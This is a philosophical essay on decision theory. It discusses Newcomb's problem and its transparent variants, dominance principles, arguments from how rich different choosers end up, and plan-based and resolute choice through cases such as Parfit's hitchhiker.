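We can apply this principle to the transparent problem by treating whether the predictor is right as the state. The table shows what each plan pays. In the conditional version, the predictor is right or wrong about what the agent would do if she saw the million. In the unconditional version, he is right or wrong about whether her plan is (one, one).

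| Plan | Conditional, right | Conditional, wrong | Unconditional, right | Unconditional, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| (one, two) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| (two, one) | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| (two, two) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the conditional version, (one, two) dominates (one, one), and (two, two) dominates (two, one). So an agent should plan to take the thousand if she sees that the other box is empty, whatever the probabilities. Dominance does not settle what she should do on seeing the million. That depends on whether (one, two) is better than (two, two), which in turn depends on the predictor's accuracy.

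In the unconditional version, (two, two) dominates both mixed plans but not (one, one), the only plan that wins the million when the predictor is right. Ex ante rules therefore allow a good deal of dominance reasoning, but they exclude treating the million as a fixed state when comparing plans, because the million depends on the plan.

### The sure-thing principle

Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, from 1954, a person comparing two options may ignore the possibilities in which both have the same outcome and ask which option is better in the rest. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, gives the example of a bet that the world will end tonight. No money will change hands if it does end, so you can decide whether to take the bet by supposing that it won't.

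Gallow states the principle with a causal condition, and its weaker form applies to any event *E* that is causally independent of how you choose. If two options lead to the same outcome whenever *E* is false, then one is at least as rational as the other if and only if it is at least as rational supposing that *E* is true.

This principle doesn't apply to the transparent problem, because before the prediction the event *E*, "I see the million", is not independent of the plan. The plans (two, two) and (one, two) lead to the same outcome when the box is empty, since the agent takes the thousand on either. When the million is there, (two, two) pays $1,000 more. If the principle applied, (two, two) would be the better plan, but in the conditional version it is $979,010 worse. An ex ante rule therefore conflicts only with a version of the sure-thing principle that leaves out the independence condition,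 and such a version would also mislead the student.

Gallow shows that the principle has a drawback for causal theorists even with the condition in place. Suppose a time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and she can stop only one of them. She knows from her history books that the library burned. If she expects to stop the general on the left, she must conclude that the one on the right has the orders, so under CDT she should stop the one on the right. Once she expects to do that, she should stop the one on the left.

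A theory is "stable", in Gallow's sense, if its ranking of the options depends only on what each option is worth in each state and how probable each state is given each option. The ranking then stays the same when an agent changes their mind about what they will do. EDT is stable, but orthodox CDT is not. Gallow proves that no stable theory that meets two modest requirements can satisfy the sure-thing principle. The first requirement is that an agent who is neutral about risk should treat a known sum like an uncertain prize with the same expected value. The second concerns a stronger kind of dominance.

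One option uniformly dominates another if its worst outcome is better than the other's best outcome. Gallow requires only that an option is irrational if every other option uniformly dominates it. Followers of EDT can accept this, since no probabilities could make such an option the better one. The same holds for plans, without any need for an independence condition. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing can pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing can pay as little as $1,000, so uniform dominance rules out neither option. If the visible box held more than $1,000,000, two-boxing would uniformly dominate one-boxing, and one-boxing would be the worse option on any of the theories discussed so far.

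### A counterexample from determinism

So far, the trouble with dominance has come from predictors who react to plans. Kment argues that the causal principle also fails for ordinary acts, in a case that Arif Ahmed devised. You can raise your arm or keep it down. Let *P* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that you would keep it down. You are certain that determinism is true and that you cannot influence the past or the laws. Your winnings depend on *P*:

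| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising your arm is $9 better in either column, and nothing you do influences *P*, so by causal dominance you should raise it. But you know in advance that if you raise it, *P* is false and you lose a dollar, and if you keep it down, *P* is true and you win one. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down, because raising it amounts to betting that you are not raising it.

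On his diagnosis, a decision theory values an act using the probabilities that the states have on the supposition that the agent performs it. A dominance principle follows from the theory if it covers only states whose probabilities are the same whichever act is supposed. Since theories differ over how to suppose an act, each has its own dominance principle. The surviving principle for plans also fits this pattern. Dominance is a poor way to choose between decision theories, because a person must already have chosen how to suppose acts to know which dominance principle to use.

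In Kment's own theory, you should value an act on the assumption that the facts outside your influence leave it open to you. His restricted dominance principle therefore adds a condition to causal independence. Each state must have the same probability whether you assume that those facts allow one act, assume that they allow the other, or assume neither. The arm case fails this condition because *P* has probability 0 if the past and the laws allow you to raise your arm, and probability 1 if they allow you to keep it down.

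His verdict on the standard Newcomb problem depends on what you believe about determinism. If you are sure that facts outside your influence do not settle your choice, restricted dominance applies and you should two-box. If you are sure that they do settle it, you should value your options as a follower of EDT would, and so one-box. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, you are evenly divided about what it expected and about what you will do, and your view of determinism doesn't affect either. By Kment's formula, you should then one-box if your credence that your choice is predetermined is above about 0.2 per cent.

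The values that the theory assigns to the acts make an odd jump. Imagine someone who is certain that facts outside her influence fix the chance of her choice at 99 per cent, then at 99.9 per cent, then at 99.99 per cent, but never settle the choice. At every step, one-boxing is worth $500,000 to her and two-boxing $501,000. When she becomes certain that such facts do settle her choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the credences he uses, which are based on the assumption that each act is possible, jump at the same point. That explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible may take this as a reason to doubt those credences.

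Kment discusses another causalist response to Ahmed's case. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that the agent ignore any outcome that she is certain her act could lead to only if the laws were violated. Winning by raising your arm is such an outcome, so you should keep it down. Kment answers with a variation in which someone tossed a coin yesterday, with a 40 per cent chance of heads. Raising your arm wins $1 if *P* is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if *P* is true and the coin landed tails. Raising it wins in every state in which keeping it down wins, and in some others. Winning and losing are both lawful whichever you do, so the proposal gives no reason to ignore either, and dominance favours raising your arm. But since *P* is false if you raise your arm and true if you don't, you would win 40 per cent of the time by raising it and 60 per cent by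 keeping it down.

James Joyce instead defends raising your arm in a close variant. He thinks that if the past and the laws determine what you do, you are not really facing a choice, so you should deliberate on the assumption that they don't. Kment doubts this and gives the example of a person who is almost certain of determinism and must bet for or against it. If she bets on determinism, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should bet against it to win the dollar, which is hard to believe.

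Someone can reject causal dominance and still defend two-boxing. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2018) also treats the principle as false and gives counterexamples, but it uses the explanation of those counterexamples to build a new argument for two-boxing, which it presents as better than the old one.

Kment's restriction also does not help someone who wants to leave the thousand behind once she has seen the million. Her credence that the million is there is then 1, and it stays at 1 on the assumption that either act is open to her (provided she thinks both might be). His restricted principle applies to this single state, in which two-boxing is better. A defender of ex ante rules can cite his work against treating causal dominance as beyond question, but she needs a different reason for leaving the thousand behind.

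### What a better-informed agent would choose

A related argument for two-boxing, which Kment traces to Nozick, rests on what you would do if you knew what was in the opaque box. Whatever you knew it contained, you would take both boxes. You know this without looking, so you should take both now.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2013) endorse a general principle behind such arguments, the principle of full information, which Greene quotes. It says that if you can work out that you would judge the same option best whatever full information revealed, you should choose that option now. On Greene's reading, this principle and causal independence between acts and states together require only that a theory give the same recommendation whether the second box is opaque or transparent. Followers of CDT meet this requirement because they two-box in both problems, and so does anyone who one-boxes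 in both. Followers of EDT don't, because they one-box when they can't see the contents and two-box when they can.

Ex ante rules also seem to satisfy the principle. In the unconditional version, the agent one-boxes whatever she sees, just as she does with an opaque box. In the conditional version, her choice depends on what she sees, so she regards no single option as best in every case, and the principle doesn't apply.

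But this result depends on the predictor having considered what she would do with the information. Suppose the box is opaque and the predictor forecasts only what she would do without knowing its contents. A friend may look inside and tell her what is there. What she plans to do if he tells her has no effect on the prediction, so the best plan is to take both boxes if he tells her, whatever he says, and one box if he doesn't. When he stays silent, she knows that full information would lead her to take both, yet she takes only one. She therefore violates the principle of full information, just as a follower of EDT does. She can answer that the predictor reacted to her uninformed choice and not to her informed one, so the two choices had different effects on her prospects. But this answer requires her to reject the principle in such cases.

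### Choosing an act on Monday

A causal theorist can accept all these comparisons of plans, including that always two-boxing is a poor plan when judged on Friday morning, and that an act may be better after every observation without being part of the best plan. Her argument is undamaged because on Monday she is choosing an act. That act does not affect what is in the account, so by her dominance principle she should take the thousand. If she has already seen her balance, she has only one state to consider.

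Making the predictor perfect doesn't weaken her reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. It therefore rejects as too simple some philosophers' view that a perfect predictor would reduce the choice to one between a million and a thousand. It also distinguishes judging whether someone's act is rational given her circumstances from also holding her responsible for mistakes that led to those circumstances, such as failing to prepare for the problem. A causal theorist claims only that two-boxing is rational given the circumstances.

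Greene compares the dispute to a disagreement over what to vary in an experiment. If we vary people's acts and hold the deposits constant, those who accept the bill gain a thousand dollars. If we vary the decision theory they follow and let the predictor respond, those whose theory leads them to refuse the bill tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so caring only about causal effects doesn't settle which one to run. A defender of ex ante rules therefore has to explain why a comparison of plans should govern a choice between acts. If the options are just the two acts, she cannot object to the states used in the dominance argument, since nothing the agent does on Monday can change them.

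## The argument that followers of these rules do better

People who let their plans govern their acts tend to end up with more money, which is one reason to do so. One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Lewis, a two-boxer, gave the argument its usual name in his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, after the question one-boxers used to taunt two-boxers. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, this is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, discusses at any length in his book on the subject.

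### From riches to rationality

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells sets out a simple version of the argument in which the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time.

1. One-boxing has the higher expected return, $900,000 against $101,000.
2. An option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return.
3. Therefore only one-boxing is rational.

A follower of CDT has no reason to accept the second premise. An option's "expected return" here is just its value under EDT, so the premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

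1. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT are richer on average than followers of CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT recommends the rational act and CDT an irrational one.
3. Therefore EDT is right about this problem and CDT is wrong.

Meacham makes a slightly weaker claim. He thinks that if we expect people who use one theory to be generally richer than people who use another, we have a prima facie reason to prefer the first theory, though other reasons might outweigh that reason.

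The argument has to be about average winnings, since a lucky two-boxer can win $1,001,000. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer who have just been on a game show. The one-boxer appeals to the law of large numbers. The more often people play, the more likely their average winnings are to be close to the expected figure, so the average over many games is a better guide to that figure than the result of one game.

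Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the transparent version of the problem to show that the argument also counts against EDT. In that version, followers of both EDT and CDT usually find an empty box, while people who would leave the thousand behind usually find the million. Gibbard and Harper thought it plainly irrational to leave the thousand, and concluded that how rich people end up is a poor guide to how rational they are.

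A defender of ex ante rules draws the opposite conclusion and restates the argument against both theories:

1. In Newcomb's problem and its transparent versions taken together, people who carry out the plan that was best before the prediction are richer on average than followers of EDT or CDT.
2. The best explanation is that they choose rationally and the others do not.
3. Therefore one should carry out that plan.

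If the agent's credences at the evaluation point are accurate, an ex ante rule picks the plan with the highest average winnings, so the first premise is hard to deny. But the rule then ranks plans by the same quantity that the argument uses to measure success, just as "expected return" was the same as value under EDT. The argument therefore depends entirely on the second premise.

A defender of EDT can try to accept only part of this argument. Gallow's one-boxer, whose views follow Ahmed's, says a comparison is fair only between people who face the same choice with the same evidence. Her friend Fred saw a million in the transparent game and left the thousand beside it, while she saw an empty box, so his greater wealth doesn't show that he chose better. This restriction protects EDT, but it also removes the advantage of ex ante rules by definition, since their followers are richer only because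 they see the million more often.

In another of Wells's cases, the second box is opaque again, but you can look inside for free and have to pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, and that taking both is evidence that the second box is empty. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Someone who plans to one-box whatever she sees can look for free and still expect $900,000. Wells calls this second person's theory insane, so he doesn't count her extra money as evidence for it.

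### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In Gibbard and Harper's case, followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT. Meacham retells a case from Frank Arntzenius that is meant to leave followers of EDT poorer. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each. You must bet on one team or the other in each game.

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) | Expected result per game |
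|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If he says she will win, a follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and one on the Yankees pays only $1. If he says she will lose, she still bets on the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 and one on the Yankees costs $2. Over the series she expects to lose $7. A follower of CDT, as Meacham describes her, ignores the announcements because they have no effect on the games. She bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7.

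An ex ante rule compares four plans, since there are two possible announcements and two possible bets. The two plans that vary the bet with the announcement are ruled out, because each would make both announcements false in some games. That leaves always backing the Yankees, worth $7, and always backing the Red Sox, worth −$7. So the rule agrees with CDT about which bet to make here, although it agrees with EDT about one-boxing in the standard problem.

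The $7 figure is less secure for CDT than for the plan. Someone who expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose can infer that the Red Sox are about to win, which gives her a causal reason to back them instead. But once she expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement means that the Yankees will win. So it isn't obvious that CDT lets her ignore what she hears, and Wells calls Arntzenius's argument ingenious but "subtly unsound". The comparison of plans avoids this difficulty because it uses only the 90 per cent chance she starts with.

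### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene tries to explain the point of the taunt about riches. He thinks of a decision theorist as both an engineer who invents decision theories and a scientist who tests them, mostly in thought experiments. He takes the idea from Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name "heads" or "tails" without conferring, with a prize for each if their answers matched. Pairs who pick at random match half the time. Most people say "heads", so they match more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its rationale.

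Greene's test has three steps:

1. Describe everything the agent believes that bears on her choice.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her credences match the real chances.
3. Work out how people fare on average in that situation as one thing varies.

The second step is needed even for Newcomb's problem. Nozick originally stipulated only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor, and your confidence doesn't determine what anyone is actually paid. To conclude that one-boxers get rich, we also have to assume that this confidence is justified.

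The result depends on what is varied in the third step. Varying acts while holding the deposits fixed favours accepting the psychologist's thousand, as before, and varying theories favours refusing it, whether or not people can see their balance. An evidential theorist can instead vary the acts and let the deposits differ too. This experiment measures a correlation, and it favours refusing the thousand unless people can check their balance first.

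Greene prefers to test theories of rationality by how well their followers do. His reason is that weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. Among people equal in ability, belief and luck, the rational ones should do best. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) develops this into a general view of practical rationality as a kind of reliability, in that rational decisions reliably produce what the agent values, given her beliefs. He predicts that, with enough time and enough variety in their surroundings, people will move towards norms of this sort.

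A causal theorist need not share the expectation. To her, a million already in the bank is luck, and a fair test should control for it like any other luck. Greene advises her to accept openly that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

Greene also restricts which problems count. Agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and the rewards must not depend on the theory an agent holds. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, he says, that would be no evidence about how good CDT is, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is useless. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever leads to it, so someone who one-boxes out of superstition gets the million too.

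### The smoking lesion

Comparing theories could go wrong when a choice is only a symptom of something bad. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which Greene takes from Andy Egan. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a condition tends to cause both. She would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer.

Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. If 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, smoking has an evidential value of −79 and abstaining −20, so it seems a follower of EDT should abstain. But nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of the pleasure without protecting her from cancer.

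Greene gets this answer from his experiment. Susan believes that neither her act nor her decision theory affects the lesion, so we imagine a population in which a fixed share of people, say 30 per cent, develop it whatever theory they follow. Smokers then average −29 and abstainers −30. Smoking is 1 better whether we vary the act or the theory.

Defenders of EDT dispute that their theory gives the wrong answer here. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, for example, Susan can notice the craving before she decides, and her choice then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. *On Functional Decision Theory* credits Ahmed and Huw Price with a convincing case that an example in which EDT really forbids smoking would have to be highly unusual.

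Greene tests ex ante rules on both the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. He holds that they should recommend smoking in the first and one-boxing in the second, and he thinks Meacham's cohesive rule has trouble doing both. To recommend smoking, the rule has to value plans by what they cause. But an agent who compares plans without any evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has already been made, and a plan can cause the prediction only if it hasn't. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing comes out ahead only if she thinks the probability that the prediction is still to come is above about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that someone with no evidence could have a definite credence about that.

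Greene's own experiment begins when a person can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made his forecast before she was born, Greene says, the test measures how good the process that produced her is, rather than how good her theory is. A predictor who relies on DNA therefore gives him no argument for one-boxing.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

The usual answer to the taunt is that the predictor has rigged the game in favour of irrational people. If someone can predict irrational acts and pays well for them, irrational people will be rich. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and James Joyce all gave answers of this kind. The imaginary two-boxer in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* says it isn't his fault that the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about it.

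Greene objects to saying that the predictor pays for irrationality, which would be a quite different game. The predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, and whether one-boxing is irrational is in dispute. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis more charitably, as saying only that the rewarded act happens to be irrational.

Meacham thinks even this version achieves little. It shows that a follower of CDT can consistently explain the one-boxers' wealth without admitting that they are rational. But an evidential theorist can reply just as consistently that an act is the rational one because it is predictably rewarded in advance. To make progress, a causal theorist needs independent grounds for discounting the wealth.

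### Unequal opportunities

Wells offers such grounds in a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but the day before the choice an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer because he has better opportunities, but he still forgoes $1,000 a month by leaving the second box. Wells says the same of one-boxers whose brains have some property that the predictor scans for.

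Greene's experiment gives a partial answer. Teaching Blue to take both boxes wouldn't change his eyes, so Bluecomb works like the smoking lesion and two-boxing is the better choice. Teaching a two-boxer to one-box before the scan might well change what the scanner finds. If it doesn't, because the scanner detects an innate property, Wells's comparison is exact and the argument from riches fails. So the case for one-boxing depends on how the predictor makes his predictions, which most versions of the story don't specify.

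*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* questions the appeal to opportunities in a different way. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own, but a hidden mechanism would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. Such cases are usually described as ones in which the agent lacks alternatives. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this description cannot also claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more than a thousand.

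Wells doesn't reject every inference from wealth to rationality. He requires that the people compared should have had equal opportunities, and he thinks that followers of EDT still lose when they do. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin puts either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000 in a box. You can take the box for nothing or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has also forecast whether you will pay, and has set a light:

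- With the cheque in the box and a forecast that you will take it for nothing, the light is on.
- With the bill in the box and a forecast that you will pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise he tosses another coin to set it.

You may look at the light first, or hand over $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If you pay for the box, he predicted that you would, and the light would then be off if the box held the bill. So the box holds the cheque, and you are sure to gain $3,000. If you take the box without paying, the chance that it holds the cheque is two thirds, and your expected gain is about $2,667. A follower of EDT therefore pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 if she pays and is certain to lose $4,000 if she doesn't, so she pays then too. She foresees all this and spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. On average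 she loses $1,000 a round, while a follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box without paying and gains $1,000.

Ex ante rules agree with CDT here too. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so a plan's value is $1,000, minus $3,000 times the probability of paying for the box, minus another $2,000 if the plan includes the fee. The best plan is to pay for nothing, whatever the light shows. If Wells's case is evidence against anything, it is therefore evidence against EDT, not against choosing by plan.

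*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* denies that Wells's example counts even against EDT. It argues that he has not described any single decision problem in which his main claim is true. The example can be developed into four different problems, and in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT.

Gallow's two-boxer starts with a similar demand for equal opportunities but eventually drops it. She tries comparing what each option would earn in the long run that a given chooser faces, but this fails in a game where the predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects you not to open. Each door then looks worse than the other as soon as you choose it. She finally proposes counting the money that a choice creates and ignoring the money that a person already has. At 90 per cent accuracy, a one-boxer has on average $901,000 in front of her and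 leaves $1,000 of it behind, while a two-boxer has only $101,000 in front of her but takes it all. By this measure, the million is no more proof that one-boxing is wise than an heir's fortune is proof that he invests well.

A drawback of this measure is that it can favour the option that pays less on average. Suppose one envelope always holds $20, and another holds $100 if a 90 per cent accurate predictor expects you to take the $20. Taking the $20 forgoes a net $70 on average, and taking the other envelope forgoes only $10, so the two-boxer must take the other envelope and average $10. She accepts that people can end up poor for being rational. The measure also depends on counting only the money created from the moment of choice. If we count from Friday morning, when a plan can still influence the deposit, a plan to one-box creates $799,000 more than a plan to two-box.

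So each side can define success to suit its own theory. *Richness and rationality* defends the view, which it attributes to Lewis and Terry Horgan, that the argument cannot settle whether CDT is adequate. Greene adds a reason to care about one measure more than the other, but it will only persuade someone who already finds it strange that being rational should leave people worse off.

### Newcomb's Revenge

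Schwarz disputes that followers of ex ante rules do better. In Newcomb's Revenge, you again choose between taking only an opaque box and taking it along with a transparent box containing $1,000. But now a demon has worked out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if you would two-box there, and nothing if you would one-box.

Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, and followers of every theory discussed so far would. But when the demon predicts correctly, people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 and people who would two-box there get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either game is more far-fetched. He says that without knowing more about the world, we cannot tell which disposition would make us richer.

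Greene's restriction doesn't exclude Revenge, because the demon rewards a predicted act and treats all two-boxers alike, whatever theory they hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that followers of functional decision theory do at least as well as others in every fair problem, but their condition for fairness is narrower. As quoted in *On Functional Decision Theory*, it requires that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This seems to keep Newcomb's problem and exclude Revenge, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma.

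Schwarz replies that the strength of the argument varies with what "depends" means. On a causal reading, the result of Newcomb's problem depends on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot influence, so the problem is unfair as well. On an evidential reading, he says, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of functional decision theory. He can vaguely see a third reading on which functional decision theory does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to the theory.

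It is also unclear where one dilemma ends and the next begins. Ex ante rules treat seeing the million and seeing an empty box as parts of one problem, because a plan covers both. But a plan can equally cover Newcomb's problem and Revenge. Suppose that a chance device decides which of the two you will face, and that you are told the result before you choose. The outcome now depends only on your behaviour within this larger game, so it passes the condition. At an accuracy of 0.99, and with both boxes taken in Revenge, the plans have these values:

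| What you would do in Newcomb's problem | Value if you face Newcomb's problem | Value if you face Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $991,000 |

One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is part of the best plan only if the chance of facing Newcomb's problem is above about 50.03 per cent. An ex ante rule can handle this game, because it recommends whichever plan is better, but it recommends one-boxing only to an agent who, at her evaluation point, thinks Newcomb's problem more likely than Revenge. The same problem arose with the collector of human types discussed earlier, but a fairness condition cannot remove it when both games are parts of a single game.

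Schwarz gives another case against functional decision theory. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows the theory too, he has children and a much worse life than a follower of CDT would have. If he followed Barnett's policy-based rule instead, he would stay childless, because his policy has no effect on his father.

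### How common each game is

The argument from riches therefore needs a claim about frequency to show that followers of ex ante rules do better in general. A reader of Schwarz's essay offered one, arguing that Newcomb's problem resembles ordinary situations in which people judge each other and then offer or withhold trust. On this view, someone who would not abuse that trust gets more of it, and people rarely reward untrustworthiness. This seems right about human life, but the reader gave no count of cases, and ordinary trust differs considerably from a sealed box and a 99 per cent predictor.

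Schwarz answered that such examples seem common only if people want nothing but money or shorter prison sentences. People also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he had already suggested that an engineer could build a successful agent by giving it such concerns. If two prisoners each care as much about the other's sentence as about their own, staying silent is the better choice under CDT. A blackmailer will leave someone alone if he knows that person is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying. Greene would explain the spread of cooperative habits as progress towards better norms of choice, but it could equally be a change in what people want.

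Greene does not need a claim about frequency, but only because he claims less. He judges theories relative to the problem under study, and he suspects that no theory does best in every problem. By this standard, one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem because theories that recommend it do best there, and how the same people do in Revenge is a separate question. But someone who must face both problems with the same dispositions cannot separate the two so easily.

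## From the best plan to the rational act

Suppose everyone agrees that the predictor is accurate and that, before he made his prediction, the best plan was to leave the thousand. A defender of ex ante rules reasons that because this plan was best, it is rational to follow it now. A causal theorist accepts that the plan was best but denies that this makes the act rational, so the defender needs a principle that connects the best plan to the rational act.

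### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual test case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and doesn't involve boxes. Carlsmith's stranded traveller is a later version of it. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver nearby stops, and he offers her a large reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they arrive, so for now he can only promise to. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

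Greene also assumes that Parfit cares only about getting home and paying as little as possible for it, so he attaches no value to keeping promises. Parfit can't bind himself to pay, and the driver can't punish him later. Once he is home, he would gain nothing by paying, so followers of CDT and EDT would both keep the money. If he follows either theory, he knows this in the desert, so he can't convincingly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without him.

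Greene puts the reward at $1,000 and the value of being rescued at $1,000,000. He supposes that Parfit has a 90 per cent chance of a lift if he would pay and a 10 per cent chance if he wouldn't. The two plans are then worth:

Pay once home: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

Keep the money: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

As Greene points out, this is a Newcomb problem in which the agent learns the prediction before he chooses. It matches the conditional version of the transparent problem, since the driver cares only about what Parfit would do if she took him home. Paying is the better plan if she is right more than about 50.025 per cent of the time, the same threshold as before.

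Writers disagree about what the driver has to detect. Parfit lets her see his beliefs. In similar stories, David Gauthier makes people's dispositions visible and John Broome their intentions. Greene thinks all three are only clues to what the person will do. If the driver thought Parfit would change his mind on the way, his present sincerity would not matter to her.

The toxin puzzle is different because the money there depends only on what you intend at midnight. Greene's advice is to form the intention to drink if you can, collect the money and then drop the intention. A passenger can't do the same, because an accurate driver would foresee that he'd drop his intention to pay, and would leave him behind. He can't benefit from the plan without carrying it out, so his case is a good one for asking whether carrying it out is rational.

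### Gauthier: acting from the best disposition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that if it is rational to adopt a disposition for making decisions, it is also rational to act as that disposition directs. In one of his examples, adapted from David Hume, you and I are farmers whose crops ripen a week apart, mine first. We each do better if we harvest both fields together. You will help me next week only if you expect me to help you the week after. When your turn comes, I already have what I wanted, so helping you only takes up my time. But if I weren't disposed to help you, I would have harvested alone. According to Gauthier, helping you is rational because it comes from a disposition that was worth having.

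Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives a fuller argument, which MacIntosh (2022) sets out in steps. The aim of rational choice is that one's life should go best. The correct way to deliberate is therefore whichever way, if followed, makes one's life go best. This need not mean asking on each occasion which act best serves that aim. Someone who always asks this ends up alone in the desert, so her way of deliberating serves the aim badly. What makes an intention or act rational is that the correct way of deliberating leads to it.

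In MacIntosh's summary, Gauthier adds the limit that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave you worse off than if you had never formed the intention. Paying the driver is within this limit, since being home and $1,000 poorer is much better than being in the desert. Carrying out a threat usually isn't. If I threaten to ruin us both unless you back down, and you don't, carrying out the threat would leave me worse off than if I had never made it.

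In the transparent Newcomb problem, Gauthier's limit allows an agent to leave the thousand when she sees the million, because she would probably have found an empty box if she hadn't intended to do so. But it forbids her to leave the thousand when the box is empty, since she would then get nothing. In the unconditional version, this rules out the plan worth $990,000. If she still one-boxes on seeing the million, her plan is worth only $10,990, so the limit gives up most of what an ex ante rule was supposed to gain in that version.

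Finkelstein argues that risk also causes trouble for theories like Gauthier's when people give assurances. Suppose you help me with my harvest and a storm then destroys it. If I now help you, I am worse off than if we had never made the arrangement, so by Gauthier's limit I shouldn't. But you could have foreseen the risk of a storm, and you may not want to help someone who will keep his word only if his harvest survives. Finkelstein considers solving this by counting a chance of a benefit as itself a benefit. On this view I did gain from your help, because it gave me a good chance of a harvest. But then someone in front of an empty box has gained too, since her plan gave her a 99 per cent chance of the million. Taken at face value, this view seems to mean that Gauthier's limit rules out very little.

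### McClennen: keeping a resolution

Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice starts with a decision the agent has actually made. A resolute chooser works out which plan has the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution even if another act would by then have a higher expected utility. Greene compares the resolution to dropping an anchor. If Parfit resolves in the desert to pay, he pays at his door because paying was part of the best plan when he made the resolution. A resolute traveller does get home, and McClennen describes his book as a brief for rationality "as a positive capacity, not a liability".

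Most people would find this more natural than an appeal to dispositions. The traveller chose the plan himself, for reasons he still understands, and he expected everything that has happened since.

However, the standard Newcomb agent may have no earlier resolution to keep. She learns about the predictor only when the boxes are in front of her, after he has made his prediction. Greene notes that a resolute chooser in this position takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does. Similarly, Gauthier's principle justifies acts that flow from a good disposition, so if she has always been disposed to take both boxes, it doesn't make one-boxing rational for her now.

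In a footnote that Greene quotes, McClennen leaves open whether one could also consider what the agent would have resolved to do if she had thought about the matter earlier. He didn't develop the idea, but it leads to cohesive decision theory, which requires only hypothetical binding.

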